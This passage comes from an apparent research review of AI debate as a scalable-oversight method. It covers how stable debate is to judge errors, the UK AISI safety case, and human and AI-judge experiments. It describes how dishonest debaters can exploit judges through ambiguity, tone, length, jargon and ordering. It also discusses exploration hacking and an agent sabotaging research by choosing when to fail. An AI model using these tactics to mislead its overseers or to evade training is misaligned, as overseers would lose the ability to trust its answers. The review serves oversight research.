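- **Rewrite:** if the protocol asks the judge a question that $R$ marks with 1, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.
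- **Infrequent:** $R$ may mark only a small share of questions, so that $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}[R(x) = 1] \leq \varepsilon$.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. She cannot win with a false claim, because Bob is allowed to correct the judge's actual mistakes, and doing so would defeat her argument. Bob can also win with any other allowed set of changes that defeats it.

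Suppose the judge answers one question about each of the 99 studies, μ gives them equal weight, and ε is 10%. Bob can rewrite nine answers. If only 49 studies support the drug but the judge wrongly accepts nine more, Alice appears to have 58. Bob doesn't have to know which nine were wrong, because changing any nine of the 58 to "no" leaves her with 49, and she loses.

This protection makes it harder for an honest debater to win. If 66 studies support the drug and the judge wrongly rejects nine, Alice has 57, and Bob can cut that to 48. To be sure of winning, she needs 68 supporting studies, because she can lose nine to the judge's mistakes and another nine to Bob. In the three-level drug debate, where changing about 0.5% of the answers can overturn the result, this guarantee holds only for ε below about 0.25%.

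The choice of μ matters at least as much as ε. Irving considers two options for μ, the questions people normally receive and the questions that trained debaters end up asking. A judge might be wrong about 1% of ordinary study summaries, all describing one unusual trial design. If Alice learns to steer debates towards that design, the judge could be wrong most of the time without violating the assumption.

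A broad μ also gives Bob too much power. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 0.1%, he can rewrite 1,000 answers, including all 99 in the drug debate, which defeats every honest argument. A commenter raised this objection with a more abstract example, a debate about whether a particular computer program ever halts. Using the debaters' own questions for μ avoids the problem, and developers can observe those questions directly. But developers then have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong on questions that two optimised systems selected.

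Real debaters also have limited computing power, and there are far too many possible questions for Bob to write down a mark for each. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol queries Cliff on each question separately and resets him every time, so his answers can't depend on how the debate is going. Anyone can check that he stays within the limit by drawing questions from μ and counting how many he rejects, without knowing the correct answer to any of them.

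Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to attack, which could be very hard. Irving does not know how to build Cliff gradually during the debate, since questions in different branches may overlap. Limited debaters can also use only sets of questions that have an efficient description. If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern that Bob can't recognise, and he can't find another set that defeats Alice, a false claim may win. Irving suspects that some meaningful guarantee would still hold, but he isn't confident.

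Another commenter asked how anyone could verify ε without correct answers to compare with. One reply suggests paying teams of experts to spend much longer on a sample of questions, which would help if μ is known. It also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. That finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

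### When the judge answers at random

With the partly random judge in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, stability becomes a condition on probabilities. A computation $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, whenever two judges $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{O}'$ differ by at most ε in their probability of saying yes to any question,

$$|a - a'| \leq K\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the probability that $M$ returns yes on a given input when it consults $\mathcal{O}$, and $a'$ is the same probability when it consults $\mathcal{O}'$.

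$K$ plays the same role as ρ but assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. The difference can be large. The values of $K$ below are for a judge who is always right and for one who makes independent mistakes.

| Argument | ρ, if mistakes can coincide | K, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 66 out of 99 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Three levels of such votes | 58 | 4.6 |
| Proof with 99 correct steps | 99 | 99 |

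Independence makes the tree of votes far more stable but does not make the proof more stable. The result in the middle row is encouraging, but it depends on an assumption that no finite test can establish.

Random answers also change what counts as a mistake. If a judge says yes to a question 60% of the time, two independent answers to the same wording will differ 48% of the time. The verifier therefore settles a dispute by repeating the question and averaging the answers. This estimates the judge's probability of saying yes, but even a million repetitions won't remove the effect of a rewording that lowers that probability from 60% to 45%.

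Averaging also requires a very large number of answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the 2023 protocol with explicit constants. For $K = 3$, the verifier has to detect an error of 1/1,800 in Alice's stated probability, and the formula requires more than 100 million independent answers to one question. The proof isn't designed to minimise this number, but any ordinary test would need millions of answers to detect an error that small, and only a model trained to imitate the judge could supply that many.

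Holland and colleagues mainly study what else a debater can do within such a margin. In their example, Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. She can bias her probabilities slightly in one direction throughout the debate. Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough bias changes her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points, while the information it carries grows with the number of steps. They also propose letting Bob challenge her average bias over many steps, which catches smaller biases but requires more work from the verifier.

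This matters for stability because the verdict can stay the same while other things the judge takes from the debate change, and an experiment that recorded only verdicts would miss those changes. However, Holland and colleagues measure the information present in the transcript, which a human reader might never notice.

### Why testing cannot replace proof

Random testing can miss rewordings that a trained debater might find, because the debater searches for ones that change the judge's answer. Suppose one rewording in 5,000 makes the judge abandon a correct answer. A test of 3,000 random rewordings has a 55% chance of including none that do this. A debater that can try 10,000 on a copy of the judge has an 86% chance of finding at least one, if the rewordings' effects are independent.

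It is just as hard to test where the mistakes fall. In the three-level drug debate, well-placed mistakes in 0.5% of the judge's answers are enough to overturn the result. Even an auditor who knew every correct answer and checked 100 of the judge's answers at random would find no mistakes 60% of the time.

UK AISI raises a similar concern about learning theory, which usually guarantees success on all but a small fraction of cases. The standard theory treats those failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can choose which cases it fails on.

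Deliberate search is a better test than random sampling. An experimenter could train a model to look for harmless rewordings that change the judge's decision, and each one it found would be evidence of instability. If it found none, a stronger model might still find some. By contrast, the soundness theorem of Li and colleagues covers every strategy Alice could use, including those nobody has thought of.

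Tests also tend to use tasks with known answers. In sandwiching, for example, researchers check whether a person working with an AI system can match someone with more expertise. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to alignment methods and so hide the methods' failures.

### Why proof cannot replace testing

No theorem can establish how a person will react to a reworded summary. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues comes with a Lean proof of its main theorem about random judges. Machine checking guards against errors like the one in the 2025 theorem on prover-estimator debate, which remained until July 2026, but it can't show that human judges answer independently or that real tasks have a small $K$.

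Some assumption about the task will still be needed even if the mathematics improves. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol with a single AI system can verify every computation that queries a black-box oracle. If the output depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Only an experiment can show whether people make different mistakes on different phrasings.

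A theorem can show that a good equilibrium exists, but developers also need to know whether training has reached it. In its safety case sketch, UK AISI proposes checking that further training brings little improvement. But improvement could also stall because the system is stuck in a poor local equilibrium, or because it is exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

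UK AISI suggests several tests for this. One is to check whether the best of many samples from a trusted model earns more reward than the trained system does. Another is to freeze one debater, keep training the other, and see whether the frozen one starts to lose. These tests could show that training had fallen short, but not that no better strategy exists. UK AISI says it does not currently know how to get robust guarantees.

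### Stability in UK AISI's safety case

The safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an isolated data centre. It relies on a hypothetical computation, $M$, that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge on each path. $M$ would take too much computation to run, so debate has to approximate it. Because training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, UK AISI claims only that the system's answers match those of a slightly perturbed version of $M$. It therefore also has to show that $M$ is stable, meaning that small perturbations don't make its answers false. UK AISI left the space for evidence blank because it was not yet sure how to support this claim.

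A separate claim in the sketch is that human judges have limited systematic error. UK AISI would support it with trial debates, but notes that it is hard to know how low the error must be. That depends on stability. A 1% error rate on the small questions might be low enough if ρ were 1, but it is far too high for the three-level drug debate.

UK AISI thinks that if the stability claim failed, the system might become less useful but not unsafe, because prover-estimator debate would return no answer to unstable questions. That seems too optimistic for the July 2026 protocol, in which Alice always gives an answer. On an unstable question, she may get almost no reward whether she is right or wrong, so training gives her little reason to be right. Developers would have to notice the low reward and discard her answers themselves.

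If they didn't, the error rate could rise, and the last part of the safety case depends on that rate. UK AISI argues that sabotaging the research would take several bad actions, and that the agent would rarely make enough mistakes in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes ten bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million at an error rate of 0.1%, and over 99% at a rate of 2%.

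Even the lower rate is reassuring only if the agent can't choose when to fail. An average rate of 0.1% over 100 runs allows 100 bad actions, and ten of them in the same run would be enough.

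## How wording, order and presentation shift human judgement

Most of the relevant experiments on how presentation affects human judgement asked people to rate AI output with no opponent to rebut it. Older work in psychology and law suggests why presentation changes the ratings.

### Tone and the errors people notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller set themselves for comparison.

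| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The instructions affected content as well as tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. The researchers also admit that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, differences in content can't easily explain why the assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'.

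*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing tone alone. The researchers had a language model add either hedges or assertive words such as "undoubtedly" to a neutral answer without altering its content. Before and after reading the AI's answer, 304 American adults gave a probability for each claim, or their level of agreement with an opinion. On average they moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points out of 100 after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an assertive one. Neutral answers also made people change sides more often than hedged answers did, but assertive answers had no clear effect of this kind. So a debater who always sounds certain may not be using the most persuasive tone.

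The AI was always right in the half of this experiment that concerned facts, so people who moved towards its answer became more accurate. The experiment measured how much tone influences people, but unlike the crowdworker study, it could not show whether tone hides factual errors.

Hedging can also help a judge. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read a worker's replies to instructions for placing puzzle pieces and rated how likely each placement was to be correct. Ratings averaged 77.6 out of 100 with generic replies and 56.1 with hedged ones. People rated correct placements 27.7 points higher than incorrect ones when the replies were hedged, but rated the two almost equally when the replies were generic. Only 36% of placements on these tasks were correct, so the lower ratings were also more realistic. Counting every drop in confidence as instability would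 therefore penalise the more informative replies.

Some changes in presentation have very little effect on judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested two kinds of explanation against no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. Average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference. The AI system's stated certainty changed confidence by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

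### Length, formatting and polish

The largest recent effect comes from a study of practising lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked lawyers which of two they preferred. The better document was also the longer one in over 99% of pairs. To measure the effect of length, the researchers replaced the worse document in 300 pairs with a version longer than the better one, then had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. If the better document had 1,000 words and the worse one had 700, the replacement had about 1,300.

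The attorneys preferred the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. The 95% confidence interval for this 26.7-point drop is wide, from 11 to 41 points, because there were only 12 attorneys.

A simple model separates length from everything else. Let $L$ be the advantage from being longer and $Q$ the remaining advantage, so that

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437.$$

This gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points and $Q = 7.0$. If the documents had been equally long, the better one would have won 57% of the time. But the model assumes that the replacement changed only the direction of the length difference. Yang and colleagues point out that the longer version may also have contained more useful analysis, so the replacement did not clearly preserve meaning, and some attorneys may have had good reason to switch. In the original pairs, a bigger difference in length did not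 make attorneys noticeably more likely to choose the longer document, which also makes a simple preference for longer documents less plausible.

The evidence that formatting shifts human judgement is weaker. In votes on a French chatbot comparison site, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning. The study did not add the bold text experimentally, so better answers might simply have used more of it. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) added fake references or decorative formatting to answers and found that both people and language models sometimes changed their preferences.

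Real references can instead improve readers' judgement. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) attached citations to a chatbot's claims about data so that readers could see the analytic steps behind each one. People rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did when the claims had no explanation. Readers who only check that a reference is present can't tell these citations from fake ones, so the benefit depends on people opening them.

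Rewriting for style also changes how people see a text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. On average they found the paraphrases clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts. They were judging style, and a reader can find a paraphrase clearer without changing their mind about the study it describes.

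More text can, however, raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 48.8%, while confidence rose over the course of the experiment.

### Order, framing and anchoring

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time when the order was random, so they favoured neither position overall. Order could still matter, because appearing second might help some answers and hurt others. The three language models tested in the paper did favour the second response, so they would be poor substitutes for people in a test of order.

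The effect of order also depends on when people answer. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed experiments in which people read short series of simple evidence. People who revised their opinion after every item tended to give too much weight to the last items, while people who answered only at the end tended to give too much weight to the first. Asking a debate judge for a running estimate could therefore shift the advantage from the debater who speaks first to the one who speaks last.

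Researchers can mistake differences between cases for an effect of the order in which they are heard. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that judges on Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, so differences between the cases could explain some or all of the fall.

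Framing effects have held up better. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with over 6,000 people in 36 samples as part of the Many Labs project and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

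People still disagree about whether framing effects are mistakes. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and he found no framing effect when the text specified exact numbers. If he is right, the two versions meant different things to those readers. Readers could also take "48 of 80 patients improved" to mean at least 48, although stating the total makes that less likely.

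Anchoring occurs when a number that should be irrelevant pulls an estimate towards it. The Many Labs project repeated an anchoring experiment about general knowledge and found larger effects than the original. In a small 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 gave about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled a 3. In a debate, Bob's probability for a subclaim could anchor the judge's answer if the judge sees it first.

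### When one piece of evidence changes the rest

Coherence shifts are more dangerous than framing or anchoring for an argument that relies on separate pieces of evidence, because they can change many answers together rather than one at a time.

In 2004, Dan Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read asked people to rate several pieces of evidence separately, and later presented the same evidence as part of a theft case. By the time people had reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to support it. Those who thought the defendant guilty, for example, now rated the incriminating evidence as stronger and the rest as weaker. Changing one piece of evidence also changed how people rated pieces that had no logical connection with it. Keith Holyoak and Simon had found a similar effect in 1999 using a libel case, where facts about the defendant's character affected whether people thought an internet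 message board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

Ratings of AI output follow a similar pattern. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question from the one on the screen. These answers were obviously irrelevant, but that had no bearing on whether their statements were true, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge relevance and truth separately. The crowdworkers still reported factual errors and self-contradictions more often in these answers.

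Suppose one judge reads the summaries of all 99 drug studies and learns early that one study's data were invented. If the judge then reads the other 98 more harshly, they may wrongly reject some of the 66 sound studies for the same reason. The ρ of 3.9 would still hold, but the smaller factor of 2.8 would not, because it assumes independent mistakes.

Seeing an AI system's answer before the evidence might have a similar effect. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict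 the AI.

That argument is reasonable if wrong answers were easy to expose, but here they usually weren't, because the questions came from specialist fields and non-experts had little time. Half the group also received research suggestions from GPT-4 but did no better than the others (73% correct compared with 74%). Since everyone saw the AI's answer before doing any research, the experiment can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing that answer first and how much from misleading search results.

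### Judging the same item twice

People also change their answers when asked the same question again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare 75 pairs of chatbot responses that they had already compared. They preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of cases. Some of the other 32% were answers of "about the same" rather than reversals. People repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

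People can be just as inconsistent at spotting errors as they are on these questions of taste. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips and later marked 90 of the descriptions again. For the Italian descriptions, agreement between the two rounds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.66 for awkward English phrasing down to 0.26 for a wrongly described action and 0.19 for a missing name. Of the missing names that annotators marked in the first round, they marked only a third again in the second.

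Other tasks produce much steadier judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair much later in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Annotators agreed with one another far less than with their own earlier ratings. This gap was smaller in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), where people's ratings of unclear images correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ratings and 0.673 with other people's.

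Inconsistency over time can come from a changed understanding of the task as well as from random noise. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores agreed more with each other than with their own earlier scores, which suggests that both had come to understand the task differently. A debate judge who learns on the job could change in the same way, and comparing the judge's verdicts from different days would then measure learning as well as noise.

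### Why close calls are the most sensitive

In the chatbot study, people were less consistent about slight preferences than about strong ones. A simple curve explains why. Let $x$ be how strong the evidence seems to the judge, $\theta$ the strength at which the judge is equally likely to say yes or no, and $s$ the amount of random variation in the judge's answers. A common model for the probability of a yes is

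$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-\theta)/s}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. If a rewording changes the apparent strength of the evidence by a small amount $\delta$, the probability changes by about

$$P(1-P)\,\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when the judge is evenly divided and about 0.01 when the judge says yes 99% of the time. The same small rewording therefore has about 25 times as much effect on the evenly divided judge.

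Odds are easier to use for larger changes. In the attorneys' second round of comparisons, the better document's odds of winning fell by a factor of three, from about 2.4 to 0.8. The table applies a change of that size to judges who start from different points.

| Chance of a yes before the change | Chance after the odds fall by a factor of three |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |
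| 99% | 97% |

This is only an illustration, because the attorneys' figures are averages over pairs of very different difficulty. But Wu and colleagues found, as the curve predicts, that tone made much more difference when people's first estimate was within 25 points of the middle of the scale than when it was further out. Part of this may be due to the limit of the scale, since someone who already agrees at 95% can move only five points further towards agreement.

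A more consistent judge has a smaller $s$ and a steeper curve. Rewording almost never changes such a judge's verdict on clear questions, but near the threshold even a tiny change can reverse it nearly every time. The same change would have less effect on a judge who answers more randomly, but adding randomness is an undesirable way to improve stability.

The threshold can also be above 50% confidence. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the judge often had to be 99% confident. A drop from 99.5% to 98.5% would cross that threshold, but it would hardly matter to a judge who only had to decide which side was more likely to be right.

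Debates tend to move towards questions that are close calls, because debaters have no reason to spend time on points that are obvious to everyone. People also contradict themselves most often on close calls, so some of the judgements that change after a rewording would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same.

### What a debate could cancel or magnify

In the experiments above, no opponent could answer a misleading presentation, so the results may not carry over to debate. Framing looks like the easiest effect to cancel. If Alice writes that 48 of 80 patients improved, Bob can add that 32 did not, and the judge then has both versions. Bob can also check a reference Alice cites and report that it doesn't exist. Corrections like these work well because they are short and the judge can verify them.

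Whoever runs the debate can balance the effect of speaking order by letting Alice speak first for half the judges and Bob for the other half. Neither side then benefits from the order on average, but a particular verdict could still depend on who spoke last.

The length of Alice's argument is harder for Bob to counter. He can point it out, but the judge doesn't know how much of the argument's appeal comes from its length. A word limit would help more than a rebuttal. Without a limit, both debaters may learn to write more, and the judge would have more to read but be no better informed.

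Tone may favour the dishonest side even when both debaters are equally good writers. An honest debater who hedges when unsure gives the judge useful information, but hedged answers were the least persuasive in Wu and colleagues' experiment. One debater can accuse the other of overconfidence, but if the judge can't check the disputed claim, the accusation is just another assertion to weigh.

Debate could reduce coherence shifts or make them worse. In a recursive debate, the judge can answer one small question without seeing the rest of the argument, so a bad impression of one study is unlikely to affect how they judge another. If the judge reads the whole exchange, a successful attack on one study may make Alice's other evidence seem weaker than it is. Protocols that need hundreds of runs would also lose some of the protection of judging questions separately if the same person judged every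 run and remembered earlier questions.

These effects are most likely to grow through training, and a debater would gain most from exploiting them on close questions. Hosking and colleagues found a possible early sign of such growth in Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human feedback. Its answers were more assertive than those of other models that people rated equally good. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that human feedback caused the difference. But if raters miss more errors in assertive answers, as the crowdworkers did, training on their ratings would reward assertiveness and leave many of the errors in place.

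## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers have tested debate with human judges since 2019, nearly always to find out whether it makes the judges more accurate. Accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Suppose judges get 80 of 100 debates right, and still get 80 right when the two sides swap places. They may have given the same verdicts both times, or they may have made 20 mistakes the first time and 20 different ones the second, in which case the swap changed 40 verdicts.

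### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments that an OpenAI team ran in late 2019. The team wanted non-experts to get correct answers from experts. It found that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous words.

For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the claim into three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds fine by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

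To fix this, the team added cross-examination, which lets each debater question an earlier copy of the other and quote the reply. The earlier copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. UK AISI notes that more recent human experiments have left out cross-examination, and asks whether anyone can reproduce its benefit. This is difficult with human debaters because a person can't return to an earlier state of mind.

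Cross-examination removes one source of instability by establishing what the debater meant. It doesn't help when a judge understands two equivalent wordings but still reacts to them differently.

In the follow-up experiments by Barnes and Christiano, some people who took part in many debates also helped think through the problems the debates exposed. This arrangement is good for discovering how a debate can fail, but much less suitable for estimating how often a small change alters a verdict, because that requires judges who don't know what the experimenter is looking for.

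### Experiments built to measure accuracy

Many later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The debaters can read the whole passage but the judge can't, which is a simple way to give the debaters more knowledge than the judge.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with stronger debaters. Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, that they hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters,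 the benefit disappeared.

In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between language models, compared with 60% without one. Letting the judges ask the debaters questions did not improve their accuracy further.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have opinions. They asked participants to judge claims about COVID-19 from the arguments, without access to the scientific articles behind them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead used unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects and divided 507 participants among several protocols. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate by themselves, while consultancy made no significant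 difference.

Debate does not always improve accuracy. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who had a one-turn debate as well as an AI assistant were about as accurate as those who had only the assistant.

These experiments mostly varied the protocol itself, such as whether the judge heard one side or two. These are large changes, and a good judge should respond to some of them. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about the effects of small changes. For instance, a judge could be 88% accurate on each of two versions of the same debates while changing its verdict on anywhere from 0% to 24% of them.

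Carro and colleagues prepared each debate in two versions, with the arguments in opposite orders, to cancel out any preference for one position. Their main results combine the two versions. Each person judged only one debate, so no one's verdicts could be compared across the two orders.

### Rewriting one side of a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came much closer to the experiment UK AISI had asked for. They took four short detective stories with known culprits and generated a debate about each. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then had a language model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four styles:

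- **Anchoring:** the speaker keeps returning to the facts presented at the start.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker uses the same facts but reasons badly from them, for example by pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- **Jargon:** the speaker uses legal or forensic language that adds no information.
- **Verbosity:** the speaker uses more words and adds one supporting reason.

The experiment included two variants for every combination of story, style and side, giving 64 altered debates to compare with the four originals. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for a correct answer.

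| Debate | Participants | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 70.8% |
| New style for the side that spoke first | 148 | 66.9% |
| New style for the side that spoke second | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues report that the new styles shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is half the difference between the last two rows. If the two groups of participants were otherwise alike, at least 17% of people would have given a different verdict if they had read a version from the other row.

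Compared with the original debates, rewriting the second speaker's arguments gained that side 21 points, but rewriting the first speaker's arguments lost that side four. The first row is based on only 72 people, so some of this asymmetry may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that it matters which side gets the new style, but much weaker evidence that the new style helps whichever side uses it.

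The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant by itself, with only about 75 people per style. The styles also differ in how well they test stability. Jargon comes closest to changing the wording without changing the meaning. The verbose arguments contained an extra reason, which a judge could fairly take into account. Fallacies made the reasoning worse, so a careful judge should have moved away from the side that used them.

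Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judgements even when an opponent has the chance to respond. Their debates don't quite test this, because they left the opponent's turns unchanged from the original debate, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy or objected to an empty technical term. An opponent who could do so might have reduced the effect. But nobody had trained the rewritten side to persuade these judges, and a trained debater might have had a larger effect.

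The questions were also hard to judge. In the original debates, participants identified the culprit about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same rewriting would probably have less effect on easier questions. It's unclear how far the result applies to recursive debate, where the judge answers one small question instead of deciding a whole case.

Few participants could tell when one side had been rewritten. They reported biased arguing in 55% of the altered debates and in 49% of the originals. The 30% who correctly named the rewritten side were less likely to believe it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the style may have protected them, but they named the side after giving their verdict, and people may find more fault with a side they have already rejected. Participants who knew about the style sided with the rewritten side just as often as those who didn't.

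Even participants who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right in 75% of cases. The difference may come from the material, since Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of each story had found most suspicious.

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. But each story had the same order in all its versions, so this compares two stories with two different ones. Among participants who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Those last two stories differ by 22 points, as much as the supposed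 order effect, despite having the same order. Isolating the effect of order would require running the same story in both orders.

### What changes an AI judge's verdict

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges tended to prefer either the first or the second answer, regardless of its content. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, looked for the same tendency across nine tasks. Their AI judges often favoured one position, and more so in debates than in other protocols. But judging every question in both orders had no significant effect on accuracy, so they concluded that randomising the order of the answers was enough.

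That is sensible advice for anyone who wants an accurate average, but it doesn't make any particular verdict more stable. Kenton and colleagues also generated a new debate for each order, so a changed verdict could come from the new arguments rather than the order. Khan and colleagues kept the same arguments and changed only their order, which is a better test of the effect of order.

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can reply to what the first has just said. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that this significantly favoured the second debater. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between alternating and simultaneous turns, and neither did Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who used 100 grade-school maths questions and a single judge model. These findings are compatible because an advantage for the second speaker need not change average accuracy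 if the honest side speaks second half the time.

More recent models still change their verdicts easily. Liu and colleagues showed their debates to six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 97 of 384 cases (25%), a model's verdict on an altered debate differed from its verdict on the original. The rate hardly depended on the style, as verbosity changed 25 of 96 verdicts, anchoring 26, and jargon and fallacies 23 each.

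However, these figures are inflated, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The rate therefore couldn't have been lower than one in six.

Comparing the two variants of each altered debate is more informative. Both variants favoured the same side in the same style, but the same model gave them different verdicts in 23 of 192 comparisons (12%). In the most extreme pair, both variants used jargon to accuse an innocent suspect, but one convinced two of the six models and the other convinced all six. Each model judged each variant only once, so some of the 12% may be ordinary variation between runs.

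Verdicts were steadier in a 2026 study of programming and logic problems. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose an answer, a second copy act as critic, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. Debate clearly improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs of models they tested. When they removed everything after the critic's first message for those three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The remaining 1% to 6% includes any random variation between runs, so that variation was probably small too.

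These judges did take the critic's arguments into account. In one case, a program had to build a tree to certain specifications, and the judge approved it after hearing only arguments in its favour. When the critic gave an example of an impossible request that the program would accept, the judge worked through the example, confirmed the mistake and rejected the program.

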